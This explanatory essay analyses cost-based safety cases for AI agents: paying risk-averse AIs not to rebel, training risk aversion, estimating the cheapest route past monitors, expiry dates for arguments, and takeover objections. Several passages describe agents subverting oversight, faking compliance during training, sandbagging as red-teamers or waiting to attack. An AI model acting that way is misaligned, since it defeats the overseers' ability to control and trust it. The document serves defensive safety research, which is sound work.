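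Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to get less and less additional value from each extra dollar, according to the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α is how strongly it dislikes risk. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $500 has 0.993, while the whole universe has a utility of 1. Such an AI would give up very little probability of getting $500 for a chance at everything else.

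Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability s and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, while an AI that cooperates believes humans will pay with probability h. It cooperates if h·(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than s, so the payment x must be more than

ln(h/(h − s))/α

Thornley and MacAskill work out the case of a 50% chance of success and a 51% chance of payment. The other rows follow from the same formula.

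| Chance that rebellion succeeds (s) | Chance that humans pay (h) | Risk-neutral AI | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% of the universe | $12 | $118,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% of the universe | $82 | $811,000 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 80% | 90% | 89% of the universe | $220 | $2.2 million |
| 89% | 90% | 99% of the universe | $450 | $4.5 million |
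| 90% | 90% | All of it | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

These are lump sums. For an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a wage of about ten cents a day. If each running copy of the AI cares only about its own money, the developer has to pay every copy, but Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this would cost only about 0.1% of what companies charge for their best models. They recommend paying many times the minimum, in case the developer has misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or how likely it thinks a rebellion is to succeed.

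An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI with α = 0.01 cooperates. With α = 1, it would steal the $10, because it would value either sum almost as much as the universe and so prefer the more certain one. A risk-averse AI therefore needs little to deter it from escalating to a large, uncertain offence, but it may need closer monitoring for small, low-risk ones.

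### Can developers train this attitude?

Leading models don't seem to have it already. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, well below its average payoff of 10. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers treat as fully risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

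However, a model's choices between small gambles can't show how it would treat enormous ones. An AI with α = 0.000001 would be almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, yet the developer could still buy its cooperation for a few million dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

Developers can't safely offer a model real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it to be risk-averse on small gambles and hope that this carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with hypothetical choices. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it gambles with astronomically large prizes. The model chose the safe option 2% of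 the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. The rate was 52% with a method based on comparing pairs of answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity instead.

Training clearly carried over to much larger stakes, but a model that takes the risky option in 30% of cases is far from safe. If it had ten independent chances to rebel and a 30% probability of taking each one, it would rebel at least once 97% of the time. The real figure could be lower if the risky choices come from a few kinds of question that the model always gets wrong.

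In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried describing a risk-averse character instead of training on sample gambles. They gave one copy of a model a first-person description, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then trained another copy to respond as the first did, without seeing the description. They repeated this with twelve descriptions on two Qwen and two Gemma models, using open-ended situations that never took the form of the test questions.

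On ordinary test questions, this roughly matched the methods of Zhang and colleagues, which train on the test's own format. The researchers then changed the format, for instance by placing the choice inside a longer task or making the model act through a tool. The best of the trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On Gemma, the older methods did as well or better. The Qwen figures also somewhat overstate typical performance, because they come from the best of twelve descriptions on each model.

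As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later. An impatient AI puts less value on future wages, so the developer would have to pay it more. At a discount rate of 100% a year, the ten-cent daily wage rises to about $1.08, which is still affordable. A bigger concern is that the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it disliked risk by the right amount. Such a model might prefer a small, certain theft to a larger, less certain wage.

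### What could undo the deal

A payment deters only if the AI expects to receive it. The developer controls almost everything the AI sees, and may have tested it with fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for real during training as well as in use, keeping one channel free of fake offers, and perhaps setting up a trust with a legal duty to pay. Small promises are easier to believe, because the developer can build up a long record of keeping them and saves little by breaking one. The AI doesn't need to trust the developer much, as long as it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

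The same condition means that the deal can stop working as the AI grows more capable, because the AI can ask for more money until no amount is enough. In the table above, an AI that is 90% sure of payment needs $82 when its chance of winning is 50%, $220 at 80% and $450 at 89%. At 90%, the developer can't buy its cooperation at any price. Humans who expect this also have a motive to break the deal early, as in other cases of shifting power. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an extremely powerful AI. They hope that weaker AIs will do enough paid safety research beforehand to make the powerful ones trustworthy.

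Training could also fail in a way that tests don't reveal. An AI that badly wants vast resources and understands that it is in training might choose the safe gambles until it has a real chance of getting those resources. Thornley and MacAskill think training for risk aversion makes this less likely, partly because the developer can tolerate many goals as long as the AI pursues them cautiously. But they can't rule it out, and experiments with imaginary money can't rule it out either.

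A reader objected on the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published the proposal, that weak AIs that rebel and fail give people a warning. If the developer pays weak AIs to behave, the only rebellions left may be those that nobody can stop. The reply was that an AI could accept payment to reveal that its goals are misaligned, which would warn people without doing any damage. That answers the objection only if the developer offers to pay for such disclosures and the AI accepts, since an AI that is paid to behave but doesn't disclose its goals gives no warning.

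## Writing and judging a cost-based safety argument

Before deploying an agent, a developer must decide whether its barriers, penalties and rewards are good enough, and for how long. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out such decisions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer states one top claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The claims apply only to a particular use in a particular setting, so a case for an agent that writes code on an isolated computer doesn't cover the same agent once it can send email.

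### From "cannot" to "not worth it yet"

An inability argument is that an AI lacks the skill to do serious harm, and a control argument is that its overseers would stop it if it tried. Both are prevention-based. An alignment argument is that the AI won't choose to do serious harm "despite being able to do so" (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). A cost-based argument allows for an agent with bad goals, as a control argument does, but like an alignment argument, it depends on what the agent will choose.

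In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote much of a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants a coding agent to help write software for robots that work beside people. They compared the case with official British guidance on employees who turn against their employer, which lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for harmful behaviour. The case covered capability and opportunity but had little on motivation, because they assumed that the agent was misaligned. A cost-based argument must also cover motivation, which is probably the hardest of the three to measure.

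The top claim of a prevention-based case might be "this agent cannot subvert its oversight". A cost-based case would claim instead that "until 1 March, subversion is not worth its cost to this agent". Both the date and the words "this agent" need care. RobotCorp's top claim is that its agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which includes any death or a loss above $10 million, over the next three months. Because the agent might become more capable during those months, Barrett and colleagues limit the claim to one model version, one set of supporting software and one set of permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the claim ends, even if the three months are not over, and the agent may only propose code until it passes the tests again.

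Under DO-330, a standard for the software tools that aircraft makers use, a change to a tool ends its approval unless the applicant shows that the change doesn't matter. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with AI governance documents, which usually have no expiry date and so remain valid indefinitely by default. The aviation rule suits a cost-based argument better, but it still isn't strict enough, because the cost of an attack can fall even when nobody has changed anything.

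### What the developer has to show

The top claim depends on six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | What could support it | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs bounded: the agent values success at no more than V, and compliance at no less than B | Choices between real rewards, with tests of patience and attitude to risk | Very weak |
| Cheapest route found: no attack costs the agent less than C₀ | Several independent teams, attacks tailored to the barrier, a safety margin | Weak, because tests can only lower the estimate |
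| Cost borne by the agent: it loses something it values by trying | Experiments that charge the agent for each attempt | Almost none |
| Decay rate bounded: the cost falls no faster than g | The same barrier tested against one new model after another | Moderate for steady progress, poor for sudden discoveries |
| Hazard maintained: the developer keeps catching or replacing agents at a rate of at least λ | Detection drills, replacement records, evidence that successors have different aims | Good for replacement, weak for aims |
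| Penalties graded: a worse offence always costs the agent more | A written schedule, and tests of whether the agent knows and believes it | Easy to write, hardly tested |

The developer has the most control over the last two rows. It can stage an offence and time its own response, or check how often it replaced its models last year. The rows about payoffs and who bears the cost are the weakest, because they concern what the agent wants. No published experiment on fines or audits has clearly given a model something of its own to lose.

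A safety argument that bounds an agent's payoffs must also bound its patience. In Saklakov's shutdown model, each attack cost has a threshold for the discount factor γ, and any agent with a higher γ, meaning a more patient one, will attack. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, a cost of 48.75 deters agents with γ below 0.99 and none above it. A developer who can't tell whether a real agent's γ is 0.99 or 0.999 can't say whether that cost would deter it.

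Testers may miss the agent's easiest route, but the developer can at least estimate how many routes they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 ways past a monitor and another team, working independently, finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second team found 60% of the first team's routes. If it also found 60% of all routes, there are about 25 in total. The teams found 23 between them, so they missed about two. Even one missed route is enough for the agent, and the estimate will be too low if some routes are hard for both teams to find.

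Testers can also overlook a route because they assume that an attacker would need to hide. Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't do severe harm without the stealth of a top human expert. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) responds by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Nobody had hidden the update. It went out through a trusted channel, and the ordinary checks failed. People who test safes allow far more time for entry that leaves no trace than for forced entry, and a developer who considers only secret attacks will likewise overstate the cost of subversion.

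All six sub-claims must be true for the argument to hold. If they are independent and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only 74% sure of the whole argument. To support a figure like RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000, each sub-claim could have at most about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being false. A false sub-claim doesn't always lead to harm, but nobody could defend numbers like these for an agent's motives. For now, a cost-based argument can't support a claim like RobotCorp's on its own, but it can strengthen a case that also relies on limits to what the agent could damage.

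### A precedent from human misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing example. Its attackers are people with little expertise and less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse, and has added filters and account bans. Clymer and colleagues argue that getting past these safeguards takes so long that most attackers would give up, not that it is impossible.

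The hypothetical developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester has got answered against the hours spent. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Testers on the main team keep their accounts, but each time the developer would have banned one, it adds the time needed to replace it to that tester's total.

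The developer then converts hours into risk, using

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The safeguards leave f(t) alone and make success take longer. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards. With them, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

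Suppose 100 people try to cause a disaster with an AI assistant's help each year. Without safeguards, anyone who works for 60 days and gets 120 requests answered has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up sooner has none. If 30 of the 100 would last 60 days, the expected number of disasters is three a year. Suppose safeguards then add half a day to each request, so that the work takes 120 days, and only 5 people would last that long. The expected number falls to one disaster every two years. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the disasters that the same 100 people would have caused without it.

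These figures are invented, and Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model is useful because it connects red-team hours to a decision. The developer sets a threshold for the risk, keeps the red team working after release, and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards to check whether a month is soon enough. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the people involved still had a lot of work to do.

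### Replacing the human attacker with an AI

Much of this procedure would work for an agent that might subvert its oversight. The developer can still measure the effort needed, compare it with what the attacker would be willing to give up, and keep testing after deployment. It should pay testers for breaking the barrier and avoid testers who own shares in the company. Unlike someone defending against criminals, the developer can also run a thousand copies of the attacker against the barrier in isolation.

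But the method Clymer and colleagues propose requires testers who are better than the attackers. This requirement is easy to meet when the attackers are novices and the developer can hire experts. If the agent is better at finding flaws than anyone the developer can hire, the hours the red team needs are no longer a cautious estimate of the hours the agent would need. Copies of the agent could do the testing, but they might deliberately underperform. The developer can plant weaknesses and count how many the copies report, which would expose a general lack of effort but not a copy that reported every weakness except one it chose to hide.

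Clymer and colleagues consider whether the model might behave differently in tests, but argue that this is unlikely to matter, partly because a model with bad goals would have little reason to help novices cause a disaster. When the model itself is the attacker, it has an obvious reason to behave differently in tests, and the developer can't assume away the behaviour it is trying to assess.

The willingness to keep trying, f(t), also behaves differently for AI agents than for human novices. Novices vary, and experts know something about how soon people give up, but copies of one agent may all make the same choice. If 1% of 1,000 novices would persist, the developer can expect about ten determined attackers. If there is a 1% chance that an agent finds subversion worthwhile, 1,000 copies also give ten attackers on average, but the likely outcomes are none or all 1,000. A safeguard that can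 handle ten attackers at a time would be enough for the novices but would fail if all the copies attacked.

A monthly review is too slow to stop an agent that needs only days or minutes to carry out an attempt. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to apply to harms that happen quickly or take only a few requests. A developer could still review the estimates in its safety case monthly, but it would need automatic monitoring to catch an attempt in progress.

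### Setting the expiry date

The timing example, in which an agent weighs a falling attack cost against the risk of losing its chance, can be used to calculate a date. The prize is worth 1,000, and an attack costs 10,000 today, falling by a factor of 13 each year. The loss hazard λ is 1 per year, so the developer catches or replaces the agent after a year on average. The table shows how the date changes if the developer has made a mistake.

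| What is true | Attack breaks even after | Agent attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's estimates | 10.8 months | 16.6 months |
| The cost falls at twice the rate | 5.4 months | 9.5 months |
| An undiscovered route is ten times cheaper | Already | 5.8 months |
| Both | Already | 4.1 months |

Both mistakes are plausible. Doubling the rate means a 169-fold fall each year, and the price of reaching a particular score on a science test has fallen at least 80-fold a year. Tailored attacks have often broken defences that looked strong in their original tests. The row for a cheaper route also covers an agent that values the prize at ten times the developer's figure, because only the ratio of cost to prize affects the date.

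A developer who wanted to allow for both mistakes would start from 4.1 months. If the developer needs a month to strengthen the barrier or withdraw the agent, the argument should expire after about three months. But a route more than 34 times cheaper than the best one known would still lead the agent to attack today.

The gap between the two columns also matters, because subversion would already be worth its cost after the break-even date, even if the agent is still waiting. So the claim that subversion "is not worth its cost" is true for only 10.8 of the 16.6 months in the top row, and for no time in the bottom two. To make it true for three months despite both mistakes, the developer would need a barrier about 3.6 times as strong, which would raise the cost of the cheapest known attack to 36,000.

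A safety case should also give the chance that an attack ever happens, because the predicted date alone can mislead. If the developer checked and replaced agents less often, the predicted attack would come later but be much more likely.

A case that is valid for only three months also leaves little time for anyone to check it. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case were six people working about one day a week for three months. A three-month case would expire just as a review of that length finished, so reviewers would have to examine the argument's structure once and then check only the numbers at each renewal. DeepMind's reviewers also recommended that a developer justify how long its case is valid and state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They asked for this because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine its case, since those abilities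 also make a model more useful.

Renewal can easily become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They add that engineers trust an aircraft because of choices made throughout its design, as well as because it didn't crash in tests. Barrett and colleagues propose testing the people who approve a case, for example by changing one assumption and asking them to predict the effect before they see the answer, but they haven't yet tried this. For the table above, an examiner might ask how the date would change if a route cost a tenth as much. It would come 10.8 months sooner, however distant it was, so an approver who expects the remaining time to shrink to a tenth has misunderstood the argument.

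### Why the visible gap is a poor guide

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why it could be a mistake for a developer to skip these calculations and review the case only when the agent visibly gains on its overseers. The paper uses a model of two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI.

In the example, one country is six months ahead of another. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both pause, the gap stays fixed, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheats a year into the pause therefore has more computing power than one that cheats at the start, so it catches up faster.

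| Follower starts cheating | Gap in capability | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | Unchanged | 12 months |
| After 12 months | Unchanged | 8.61 months |
| After 24 months | Unchanged | 5.74 months |

Suppose the countries had agreed at the start that inspectors must detect cheating within a year. If the follower began cheating in month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the standard but still been too late.

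Gan also calculates how long both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. With the example's payoffs, they would pay until month 18.9. If they needed two months to respond to a violation, they would pay only until month 10.9, and if monitoring cost twice as much, they would never agree. The payoffs are illustrative, so these dates aren't forecasts. The shrinking response time is the more reliable result, since it depends only on computing power continuing to grow.

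A developer can make the same mistake by comparing its agent with its monitor on test scores alone. Even if both scores improve at the same pace, the agent may need less time to get past the monitor because it may have gained more computing time, more copies of itself or better tools. If so, reviews should become more frequent. In Gan's example, reviewing twice within each catch-up period would mean reviews every 6 months at first, every 4.3 months after a year and every 2.9 months after two years. Unlike the countries in Gan's example, the developer can hold the agent's computing allowance fixed.

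Gan's figures illustrate how much less monitoring deterrence can require than prevention. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter the follower would catch it in time in only 32% of cases, which is enough because the follower would lose so much if caught. Reducing the chance of successful cheating from 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. A developer that relies on deterrence can therefore do much less monitoring, but if it has misjudged what the agent wants, that monitoring will fail about two times in three.

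### The case for accepting only prevention

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would not accept that bargain for a very capable AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's central claim is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Applied to barriers, their view supports a strong objection to everything in this section.

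Any barrier that people build has finite strength, so an agent that keeps growing more capable will eventually be able to cross it easily. Making the barrier a thousand times stronger only delays this. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *AGI ruin a list of lethalities* about an agreement among powerful groups not to build dangerous AI, which he says "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it". The agent also decides by its own estimate of the cost, which may be far lower than its overseers' estimate. *AI safety mindset*, an essay that compares AI safety with computer security, warns that something smarter than its designers may think of methods they didn't foresee. Overseers might estimate the cost of an attack at 10,000 units when the agent knows how to do it for 100, and no test they can think of would show them the difference.

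Engineers in other fields learn from failures, but with a powerful AI, one failure might leave nobody to learn from it. Gradual progress doesn't remove this problem, as a participant argues in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At some point, people will have to rely on a barrier against an AI that could defeat them, with evidence only from AIs that couldn't.

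The timing model supports the first part of this objection, and a cost-based argument with an honest date already allows for it. The point about the agent's own estimate is more serious because it makes the date unreliable. This is the unsolved problem of testers being weaker than the attacker. Once an agent is clearly better at finding attacks than the best available combination of people and other AIs, the developer can't support the sub-claim about the cheapest route, and the whole argument fails.

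However, if no finite barrier can hold against an agent, a claim that subversion is impossible also fails, so the developer can't use a prevention-based argument instead of a cost-based one. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning leads to not building such an agent at all, and a safety case should leave room for that answer. Barrett and colleagues point out that RobotCorp could have trained its engineers better or bought ordinary software tools, but had already ruled out these options by asking only whether the coding agent was safe.

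### Do weaker agents buy useful time?

The usual reply is that weaker agents come first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes the version held by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects people to build systems as smart as a cat and then smarter ones, adding guardrails as they go. It contrasts this with Roman Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent control to a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as hopeless as perpetual motion. A cost-based argument does not have to show that control will be permanent, because it needs renewing every few months and the developer can refuse to renew it.

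The faster agents improve, the less warning weaker ones give. Suppose the cost of an attack falls 100-fold, from ten times the prize to a tenth of it. This takes 21.5 months if the cost falls 13-fold a year, and about 12.6 months if it falls 80-fold a year. A developer that introduces a new model every six months would see between two and four models on the way from clearly deterred to clearly undeterred, which is enough to notice a trend but not to measure it well. Testing each new model also makes generalising easier, because each prediction has to cover only a 3.6-fold or ninefold fall in cost instead of a 100-fold one.

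MIRI doubts that there will be so many steps. In *The Problem*, it points to games such as Go, where AIs spent little time at the level of the best humans before far surpassing them. The comparison may exaggerate how quickly agents will get better at subversion, because they can't practice it the way a game program can play itself millions of times. But a single discovery could have the same effect as a jump in ability. Weaker agents may also give no warning, either because they are waiting or because the developer has deterred them, so a developer that sees no attempts learns little about how the next model will behave.

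The extra time helps only if people use it. A commenter on *The Problem* estimates that three years of work with AIs near human level would make a takeover look about a third as likely. This is one person's estimate, and even a fall from 30% to 10% would leave a risk a thousand times RobotCorp's limit. Many people hope to use the time to have AIs work out how to align their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage quoted in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, that human scientists have made little progress in understanding intelligence in seventy years, so an AI that could do the job would already have to be very smart. Such an AI might be too capable for the barrier that was supposed to provide the extra time.

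That is a good reason not to count on the most ambitious use of the time, but it has less force against smaller projects. Finding flaws in a monitor, writing a replacement for it or testing whether a charge deters an agent doesn't require an AI that understands minds better than people do. A developer who can name such a project and finish it before the argument expires benefits from delay, but one who plans only to renew the argument gains nothing and will face a more capable agent at the next review.

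On balance, the prevention view is right about agents that are far more capable than their testers, and a developer shouldn't use a cost-based argument for them. When skilled testers can still match an agent, the objection is a reason to rely on the argument only for a short time, not to reject it.

### Signs that an argument shows only delay

A safety case may claim deterrence when its evidence shows only that an attack will come later. The following signs should make a reviewer suspicious:

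- The top claim has no date, or the developer can't say which assumption would move it.
- The author calls the barrier "ten times stronger" without comparing the cost of an attack with the prize.
- The main evidence is that no agent has attacked so far.
- The cost is in dollars or computing time that the operator pays for.
- Subversion would already pay today, and the developer is counting on the agent to wait for something easier.
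- The testers are less capable than the agent, or attacked the barrier without looking for ways around it.
- The developer counts replacing the agent as protection, but trains the replacement in the same way.
- The last renewal reused old measurements, although the model, its tools or its computing allowance had changed.
- Nobody has said what will happen to the agent's permissions on the day the argument expires.
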